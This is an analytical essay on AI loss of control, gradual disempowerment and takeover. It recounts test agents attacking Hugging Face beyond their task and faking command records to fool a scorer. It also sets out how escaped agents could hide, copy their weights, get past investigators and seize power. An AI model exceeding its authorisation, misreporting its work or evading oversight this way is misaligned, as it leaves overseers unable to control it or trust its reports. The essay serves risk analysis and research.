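The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) denies that any of these systems escaped. It argues that they remained under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped watching. The column quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who blames the people who failed to make the test safe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident entirely, and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look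 powerful. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that OpenAI had relaxed its controls and underestimated how effective the model would be at finding an unexpected way to succeed.

Much of this is right, and OpenAI's own findings support it. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software of its public products, the tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating and so had unintentionally encouraged the behaviour.

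The column's claim that the agents were still under control is harder to accept, because OpenAI did not know what they were doing to Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to attack a specified target through one specified weakness. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned. The column also presents the incident as the result of an experiment in removing safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking in order to measure hacking, but it had left a barrier around the test, and the agents got through it.

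The operators can be to blame for negligence in an incident where the agents also disobeyed, and that blame doesn't change the fact that the agents escaped control.

An experiment suggests that both matter. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), *The Missing Boundary* (2026) ran agents 1,800 times while varying the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and the opportunity to do something unsafe. Loss of control occurred only when weakened constraints coincided with a real opportunity, and restoring the constraint eliminated it. This supports Khlaaf's view that better engineering would help a great deal. But when OpenAI tried to restore its constraints in July, the agents found another gap within days. Operators who rely on constraints have to make them strong enough for the models they are testing, which becomes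 harder as the models improve at hacking.

### Degrees of loss of control

Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. *The Missing Boundary* counts any action outside the operator's authorisation that has an observable effect and that no safeguard interrupts, so forbidden thoughts and blocked attempts don't count. Both incidents meet this definition, including Gemini's, which was apparently a mistake about which systems were real. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which arguably happened at OpenAI as early as May. Neither incident meets the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because people regained control and the losses were bearable.

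Asking how much control people lost is more informative. Stix and colleagues rate severity separately from persistence, so an incident can be terrible but brief, or minor but hard to end. They used economic cost as a rough proxy when placing scenarios on these scales, and they warn that their category boundaries are inexact. The Hugging Face intrusion was probably a "deviation", their lowest category, since one company had to mount an emergency response and lost some private data. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of IST's own scale. In each, a model had crossed its boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation.

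The summer's incidents therefore showed AI agents escaping control but not causing the major harm that would make a loss of control serious. That may have been partly luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the costs might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target with weaker security, such as a bank, hospital or government agency. The July agents had a reason to attack Hugging Face but none to attack a hospital. However, an agent whose assigned work already involved a hospital's computers could do serious damage with no more skill than they had.

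### What would make it permanent

An incident could do more harm without becoming permanent. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting the models down. To avoid being shut down, they would have needed to run somewhere OpenAI could not reach, or to hide from OpenAI that they were running.

To run elsewhere, the agents would also have to reach the company's stored copy of the model's weights, copy these very large files without interruption, and find powerful enough computers to run them. Then they would have to keep paying for those computers, or keep stealing time on them, and move whenever somebody found them. Skill at hacking helps more with the copying and the theft than with earning money or passing identity checks, although an AI might persuade a person to do those last two things.

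An AI system that stays hidden inside the company needs no outside computers. METR uses the term *rogue deployment* for a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

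The July agents did not conceal themselves well from people, and mostly were not trying to. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' commands, but the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. The agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, and they discussed their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read. They also had no reason to continue indefinitely, because an agent trying to pass a test has little use for a hidden base once the test is over. A permanent escape would require agents that have longer-lasting goals and keep those goals out of any reasoning people might read.

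Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, expects that leading agents will probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, according to Platformer. Cotra adds that another jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to try. The forecast is plausible because agents are rapidly getting better at hacking and teamwork. But hundreds of cooperating agents spent days looking for a general way to fool a scorer and, as far as METR could tell, never found one. Hiding from a company's security staff for months would probably be harder.

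Avoiding detection could become easier for AI systems if staff depend on AI to investigate. METR's investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

A hidden deployment isn't permanent if people can remove it once they find it. To be permanent, it would have to withstand everything that Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July, and probably the police and other companies' AI. An AI might manage this through its own abilities, for example by copying itself faster than people could delete the copies. It might also be hard to remove because people can't do without it. Bengio and colleagues stress that the systems an AI works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take all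 matter. If agents ran a power grid and nobody else knew how to, switching them off might do more damage than leaving them on. People would have granted that access deliberately, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to grant more. Stopping AI no more capable than the July agents could then be extremely damaging.

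## When people lose influence step by step

People could respond to the attack on Hugging Face by cutting the agents off. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to stop, because the AI systems might be doing what their owners ask. If thousands of companies and ministries replace staff with AI to save money, and the AI does the job well, nobody has an obvious reason to switch it off.

Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the term, begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and companies and governments also need people. A king who can't collect taxes or raise an army without his subjects has to keep them alive and fairly cooperative, even if he never asks their opinion. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that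 AI could remove it, and that voting and shopping would then lose much of their force too.

Employers replace workers with AI, so people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Managers also hand over decisions to AI, because a firm is slower if a person has to approve every purchase. A government that gets its money from AI companies and uses AI to police the streets and draft laws needs less from its citizens.

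In culture, AI systems come to write much of what people read and watch, and become companions to many of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the theory, accepts its point that a harmful ideology can flourish for much longer if machines do the work. In the past, ideas that killed their followers or stopped them from working put a society at a disadvantage.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose voters want a law that protects jobs. They can no longer go on strike for it, as they could have ten years earlier. The companies that profit from automation have more money than before to campaign against the law, AI-written media may persuade some voters that it is foolish, and the government now depends on those companies for revenue.

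### A state that no longer lives on wages

The change in taxes is the easiest of these to quantify. The figures below are invented and describe a state whose revenue doubles while wages shrink.

| Revenue from | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 70 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI firms | 5 | 150 |
| Everything else | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Today a general strike that halved the year's wages would cost the state 35% of its revenue, but later it would cost 5%, which the state could cover by borrowing.

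The state's reasons for spending change too. A training programme that costs 4 and raises wages by 10% brings in 7 in extra tax revenue today, but only 2 later. New power lines that also cost 4 and raise the AI firms' taxable profits by 5% bring in 0.25 today and 7.5 later. A government that cared only about revenue would fund the training today and the power lines later.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this future with states that live on oil revenue and have little financial reason to look after their people. The comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because a state can live on oil and still be accountable to its people or keep them comfortable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens but give them little say in government.

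Real governments also care about more than revenue. Pensioners in rich democracies earn little from work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. The state in the example is twice as rich, and its voters could demand that it pay everyone an income. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on this kind of safeguard when it argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

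But votes matter only if officials count them and the losers leave office, and both have often depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, and their coup collapsed within days, partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. An automated army would refuse only if somebody had designed it to. The example therefore shows that citizens would lose one kind of leverage, but whether they lose their influence depends on whether AI also replaces the soldiers, police and officials who enforce their votes.

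### Ordinary skill across most jobs

This argument assumes that AI can do most of the work that gives people leverage, either better or more cheaply than they can. This is bounded superiority, and the advantage in quality could be small or nonexistent. An AI that processes insurance claims no better than a clerk, but at a tenth of the cost, is good enough to replace the clerk. None of the AI systems needs a decisive strategic advantage, a hidden plan or any wish to rule.

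The premise is much more demanding about breadth. It covers programmers and accountants, but also electricians, nurses, lorry drivers, tax inspectors and soldiers, so it requires capable robots as well as software. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to rewire a house. The AI also has to be reliable without constant help, and OpenAI's research agents still needed that help in October 2026.

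Employers also have to adopt the technology, and laws, unions, customers and habit can delay that for decades after it works. However, people could lose some influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the members of such a team mostly approve what the AI suggests, the team's output may drift from what they would have chosen, and the team may still outperform people who work alone.

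The evidence from 2026 on AI and jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

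These studies provide very little evidence about political influence. A 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer still has a vote, and probably had little other power to lose. People could also lose influence without losing their jobs, if officials approved whatever an AI recommended. A more informative measure would be how many essential services could keep running for a month if their staff stayed at home.

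### What dependence is worth

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to make the role of dependence precise. In the model, people and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. People need a share *x* of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

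Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Cooperation with people then adds only 1 − θ of its full output, so it will not give up more than that fraction of the resources for their help. A deal can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − x

If keeping human labour and institutions running takes a larger share than *x*, that share replaces *x* in the formula. The AI's productivity does not appear in the condition because it multiplies the AI's output with and without people by the same amount. An AI that still needs people to run its power stations has to keep paying them, even if it is a thousand times more productive. A much weaker AI can stop paying people if it doesn't need them.

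In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, if AI makes the resources in human hands five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. A deal that keeps people at least that well off is then possible until the AI could produce 80% of its full output alone. If AI makes those resources 20 times as productive, the limit rises to 95%. If the AI could produce all of its output alone, no such deal works, however rich the world has become.

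The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Because the supply of AI is limited, it would be more profitable to save it for the work where its lead is greatest, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people would add something, which may not be enough to earn the share they need. Smith makes an exception for the case where people can turn energy into more computing, since using energy that way could then be more profitable than using it to keep people alive.

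People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI with strong bargaining power pays them only enough to keep them working, and they may undercut one another. Suppose AI firms still need human electricians, but millions of unemployed people could retrain for the job. Their competition pushes the wage down, even though the firms could not operate without any electricians. People therefore have real leverage only if they can jointly withhold something essential. Proposals to control AI through the supply of chips would give that leverage to whoever controls the chips, and everyone else would depend on how those people treat them.

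Mohseni assumes that independence grows with capability rather than deriving this from the model. The assumption is plausible for office work, where better software means fewer staff. It is less certain for chip factories and power grids, which need people in many trades, because replacing them would take many robots.

### Most people, or everyone

In the model, the AI is a party with its own preferences. If AI remains a tool, the people who own it are the other party, and they might gain all the power that everyone else loses.

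The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that humanity as a whole would lose power only if the AI was misaligned, though most people might end up powerless. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If it does earn wages, competition between copies may push them down to the cost of running the computers, and governments can tax whatever is left. A few dozen people run the leading companies and the most powerful states. They seem unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all lose control, because honest AI advisers could warn them and so few people would have to agree.

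Kulveit replied in the discussion beneath the critique that shares and taxes protect people only as long as the state enforces property rights and collects the taxes. He also doubts that the people nominally in charge of large institutions control them. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. AI that serves an institution might likewise put the institution's interests ahead of those of the person in charge.

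Another participant pointed out that British kings lost their power partly through force, when Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. This weakens the analogy considerably, because many later concessions came from monarchs who knew what had happened to earlier ones.

Kulveit's point about institutions is stronger where leaders can be replaced. A chief executive who insists on approving every decision may lose the job to somebody who doesn't. But the directors who appoint the replacement are also human, and they can tell the company's AI to make money and let them decide how to use it. To show that the directors would lose power too, Kulveit needs to explain why keeping that final say would put them at a disadvantage.

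The critique offers a possible reason when it tries to make the best case for the theory. Two countries might both want to slow down, but neither could trust the other's AI to keep a promise. To check, one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, and the second country might refuse because it suspects spying. Meanwhile, people who profit from AI could adopt beliefs that excuse giving it more control, and companies could stop selling AI that contradicts them. The author found this more convincing than expected, but still guessed that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The theory is therefore better supported as a claim that most people would lose influence than as a claim that everyone would.

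### Whether people would put up with it

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progresses and spreads without interruption while society does nothing to stop it, although people rarely lose their livelihoods without protest. In these scenarios, every feedback loop worsens people's loss of influence. The outcome is also fairly uniform around the world, even though the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

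Jedlička expects organised conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people whose jobs it has taken. Fear of powerful AI might even cause an upheaval, the "social singularity" of the title, that redirects or stops development before such AI arrives. The precedents include the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

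The criticism about assuming uninterrupted progress applies most clearly to a different model Jedlička discusses, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which explicitly assumes no outside disruptions except limited resources. It is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument needs AI to take over most work eventually, so a ten-year pause would delay the outcome without preventing it. They had also considered that people might resist by trying to protect their economic position through politics and culture. But they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both, and that a state with AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolution.

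The precedents suggest that resistance is much more likely to succeed while employers and armies still need the people resisting. The Luddites did not stop the machines, whose owners had the army on their side. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed scripts from them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that much of the work on this risk can wait because society will understand a slow problem better as it unfolds, but by then people might no longer have the means to act on what they know. Mohseni therefore recommends securing binding commitments about the future while people can still halt the transition.

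Jedlička concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. The critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, worldwide and inevitable, but it doesn't show that people would win.

### Permanent loss and extinction

A loss of influence becomes an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and drastic, which might happen through a collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event with a single source, such as the arrival of a hostile superintelligence, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from "accumulative" risks, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions. Each disruption damages part of society and makes the other parts more fragile, until some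 trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

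A scenario in which AI causes a collapse by spreading lies and breaking power grids requires less capable AI than Kulveit's scenario, because weak systems can do both without being able to replace the workforce. In Kulveit's scenario nothing has to collapse, and the economy might be growing faster than ever while people lose their place in it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread quickly around the world, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. They would still have farmland, libraries and a great deal of salvageable machinery.

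Kulveit's ending could be permanent without a collapse, but only if something stops people from taking their influence back. The amount of capability matters again here. In Mohseni's model, people who have nothing to offer an independent AI can still bargain if they can do enough damage to it. If they need a fifth of all resources, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. Suppose they can destroy 30%. If the AI's productivity then grows tenfold and people's ability to damage it doesn't grow, the same attack destroys only 3%. That is too little unless people can by then live as well as before on less than 3% of the resources.

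People without leverage of either kind would depend on the AI giving some weight to their welfare. Mohseni calculates a minimum for this weight, α, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the AI values nothing else):

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

Here κ is the AI's productivity and *b* is human welfare before AI, which the model sets at about 0.63. If people need a fifth of the resources, the minimum is 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when it is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. The exact values depend on the units, but the minimum rises with productivity whatever the units are. This is because a more productive AI gives up more when it leaves resources for people, as long as it can always use more. The minimum stops rising if the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if the share that people need shrinks as fast as productivity grows.

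Competition could also erode this goodwill. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave 20% of their resources to people, while less scrupulous ones keep everything and use it to expand. If monitors catch half of the unscrupulous systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%. That is less than the 20% the well-behaved systems give up, so the unscrupulous systems have the advantage and spread.

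Permanent AI rule requires an advantage that no human coalition could overcome. No single system has to be brilliant, because that advantage could come from thousands of ordinary systems that together run the armies, farms and power stations. But anyone who argues that cheap AI clerks lead to permanent AI rule has to explain how AI came to control all of those, and why nobody took any of them back in time.

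Extinction requires still more, because people don't die just because the economy no longer needs them. Mohseni mentions that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses survived because some people like them and can easily afford to keep them. Humans can also grow their own food, and they would fight for the land they need. An expanding AI economy might starve people by outbidding them for land and energy, but this would have to happen everywhere, despite resistance from billions of desperate people and any AI still working for them.

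## When AI systems seize power

A takeover differs from gradual disempowerment in that AI systems take power instead of being given it. It could happen much earlier, before AI runs the farms and power stations, but only if the AI systems could beat people who were trying to stop them. Karnofsky argues that this doesn't require superintelligence, because enough AI systems of roughly human ability could win by working together.

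He supposes that people keep building AI systems that, for some reason, cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether those systems would succeed. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

### From one model to hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky starts with a single AI that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training has the hardware for a great many copies. He measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that chips perform, and bases his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10^30 FLOP, and each copy then uses 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing that trained the model could instead run

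10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^8

copies for a year. That is about 300 million, or over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks their number could reach billions and their economy could rival the human one. Because people could switch off the computers, the copies would need a safe base. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or hide on their developer's machines by faking records of useful work. From there they would design weapons, build robots and break into other people's equipment until they were strong enough to attack. Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this, because one escaped system could copy itself onto all the computers that nobody was using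 for AI.

Karnofsky says we should worry about these AI copies because we would worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. But the copies would at first run in buildings we own, so they would be within our reach in a way that people on another planet would not.

### The same calculation with today's chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run of that size, Karnofsky's method gives about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly 2,000 times fewer than his own estimate. He gets the larger number by assuming that human-level AI needs an enormous training run. If a smaller run is enough, such AI arrives sooner but with fewer copies at first. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020,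 and at that rate they would reach 10^30 FLOP within five years of Grok 4.

A developer also has more hardware than it uses for one training run, so it is better to count how many AI workers all its chips can run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in 2025, and converts this into human workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do.

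OpenAI was then using the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run its models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If all those chips were used this way and did as much work per chip as OpenAI's, they could do the work of 175 to 230 million people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in a year. The same growth during 2026 would raise the total to the work of 450 to 600 million people. Karnofsky's 300 million copies work day and night, so they would do the work of at least 900 million people on eight-hour shifts. By the end of 2026, the world's chips could therefore run about half the workforce he imagined, though any one company could run only a small part of it.

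These totals may be far too high for the work a takeover would involve. An agent on a long project has to keep a lot of material in working memory, which slows the chips down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model if requests were short, but only 500 million if they were very long. At GPT-5's rate of tokens per task, 500 million a second is equivalent to just 5 to 54 million people.

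Hardware is improving especially quickly for long projects. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to *Data Insights*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that this figure is theoretical, that the GB300 reached about half its calculated speed in a check with one model, and that Epoch expects growth to slow. Even so, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace to have ten times as many AI chips by the end of 2028. At OpenAI's ratio, that would be enough for nearly three billion workers.

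AI workers as capable as people are in short supply in late 2026. Epoch AI gave six AI models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*Our latest work*).

### What numbers leave out

In 1900 Britain ruled nearly 300 million Indians with about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers. Indians could have driven the British out if enough of them had acted together. Similarly, a vast population of AI systems might fail to seize power because it was divided, and a much smaller one might succeed because people were divided.

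The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that AI systems can cooperate without being told to, but the agents all ran inside one company and were taking the same test. Karnofsky's scenario works best if AI systems all over the world join in, including most of those that people would turn to for help. When a reader asked why they would, he said he saw no clear answer, though similar training makes shared goals more likely. Even identical copies can have opposing interests. For example, two copies of a model that are each trying to make money for a different client would compete for the same contracts.

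The copies also need their safe base. Karnofsky thinks a huge population could live in a small space, perhaps underground, but it would need a lot of power. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, AI doing the work of a million people would need about 75 megawatts, enough for 60,000 homes and too much to hide in a cellar. AI doing the work of ten thousand people would need less than one megawatt, which a front company could rent without attracting attention. Better chips will lower both figures.

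Physical means are harder to get than computers. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran plants. A million extra physicists working remotely would have shortened the calculations but could not have built the plants. AI systems without robots would have to hire people for this kind of work, and any of those people might reveal the plan.

### Power to do things and power over people

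Karnofsky assumes hostile AI. The usual argument for expecting it starts from the milder claim that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek money, computers and influence, because these would help it achieve that goal. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) asks whether people would lose power if AI gained it.

According to a simple argument, people will lose power because AI will gain it, and whenever someone gains power someone else loses it. Bales finds that this argument relies on two different meanings of "power". Power *over* others is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, so one person can have it only if someone else is subject to it. Power *to* achieve things can grow without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. The reasons for expecting AI to seek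 power concern the power to achieve things, but only power over others necessarily comes at someone's expense.

He also distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- *Domination* is being under illegitimate power. A basketball coach who drives the players hard, with their consent and for their good, has power over them without dominating them.
- *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.
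- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could lose their say in most of what civilisation does and still live as well as ever. For example, Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy.

An AI that mainly wanted to achieve things might still have reason to rule people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Bales points out that both reasons apply only in a middle range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't rule anyone, while a vastly superior one does the work better itself and has little to fear from people. If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through this range. But the range might not exist, because any AI able to rule people might already have no use for them. An AI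 might also rule people for a while and then leave them alone.

Extreme capability isn't reassuring, however, because an AI could also take what people need without ruling them. Whether it would do so depends on how many resources its goal requires. An AI whose goal is to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, always has a use for more land and energy. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have unlimited goals like the second.

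He ends with ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment draws on. Among them are that some AI systems will have such broad goals, that people won't be able to control those goals well enough, that the systems will outnumber people and surpass them at relevant tasks, that people will voluntarily give the systems a lot of power, and that the systems will do better by using force than by cooperating. Not all ten have to be true, but the case is much weaker without them. He concludes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about what would follow from their assumptions, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

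The growth in chips since 2024 makes Karnofsky's claim about the number of AI systems easier to accept, but it isn't evidence about their goals. The systems he describes would probably begin in the Goldilocks zone, because they would need people to run mines and power stations. They would have a motive to rule people and, until robots could do that work, to keep them alive.

### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

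The philosopher Leonard Dung argues for a much stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely through extinction. His argument has five premises, each building on the one before:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
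4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

As Dung acknowledges, the last premise is almost true by definition, because he calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. Whether people could resist therefore bears on the first premise.

Dung thinks the first premise can hold without superintelligence. He expects it would be enough for AI to surpass people in virtually every mental skill. He thinks many kinds of AI would also be enough if they surpassed people only in skills that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. He adds that AI thinks faster than people, never tires, can multiply and may improve itself, and that people might give it control of infrastructure.

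But an AI can be better than people at hacking and strategy and still lose a conflict with them. Dung explains his strong sense of "capable" by saying that Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player in the world, is capable of beating him. Carlsen would probably lose to a good club player if he started without his queen, and an AI would start a conflict with far fewer resources than humanity has. A system with a 30% chance of success would be extremely dangerous, but it would not count as capable in Dung's sense. His first premise therefore assumes a permanent decisive strategic advantage. An AI with bounded superiority would have such an advantage only in favourable circumstances, for instance if it already controlled weapons or if nobody else had comparable AI.

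Dung's evidence that people could build such AI by 2100 is that models have improved at nearly everything as developers made them larger, and that the computing available for training might grow ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. This is good evidence that AI will surpass people at most mental work this century, as it already has in parts of mathematics, but much weaker evidence about who would win a conflict.

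Dung supports the third premise by pointing out that many companies and states will build powerful AI, so a single failure of alignment is enough. But a misaligned system will then also face many others of similar strength, and the more of them there are, the harder it is for any one system to have a decisive advantage. Dung doubts that well-aligned AI would protect us, because he thinks this would require, among other things, that alignment is fairly easy and that the first developer is responsible and has an AI that can stop everybody else's. Those conditions are demanding if the aim is to prevent every takeover for the rest of the century, but defeating one particular attempt takes only enough defenders who are not on the attacker's side.

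The fourth premise depends on capability too. Dung says such an AI would lose little by trying to disempower humanity compared with what it could gain. This is true of a system that is nearly certain to win, but one with a limited advantage would risk losing everything it has.

### Rivals and bargains

No developer has most of the world's computing power. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's share was 10% to 15% of the computing power operating worldwide. If OpenAI's models had rebelled and kept control of all its chips, others would still have had six to nine times as much computing power.

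Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies does not protect people if the companies' AI systems side with one another against them. That is correct, but forming such an alliance would be risky for the systems. Suppose the plot needs systems from ten developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining and a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is only 35% (0.9^10). That chance could be much higher if all ten learned similar goals from similar training, because they would be more likely to agree.

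An AI might also achieve many of its goals peacefully. Bales compares it to a country that can get its neighbour's products by war or by trade. War harms even the winner, and people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. If several AI systems were competing for power, people could ally with some of them against the rest.

A simple calculation shows how this could deter an AI. Let *s* be the share of its goals that an AI can achieve by cooperating, *p* its chance of winning a conflict, and *d* the share of the prize that the fighting would destroy. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, a takeover is worth trying only when

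p(1 − d) > s

Suppose an AI can achieve 30% of its goals peacefully, and a war would destroy 40% of what the winner could gain. The AI should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If war would destroy 80%, it should not attack even if it is certain to win. An AI with modest goals might achieve nearly all of them by cooperating, so hardly any war would be worth the risk. But an AI that expects people to delete or retrain it has almost nothing to lose, so it might attack even with a slim chance of winning.

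Peaceful agreements also have to last. If the AI's strength doubles every year, its promise to share will be hard to enforce in three years. People who foresee this may decide to shut it down while they can, which gives the AI a reason to act first. Bales adds that trade can become a means of control, as critics have said of international lending, so avoiding a war wouldn't guarantee that people kept their power.

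### Nuclear retaliation

Bales suggests that people might deter even a wholly selfish AI from seizing Earth's resources if they had sufficiently destructive weapons that they could still use after being attacked. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate. Nine states have about 12,000 warheads between them, and some of these warheads are always at sea in submarines that are very hard to find.

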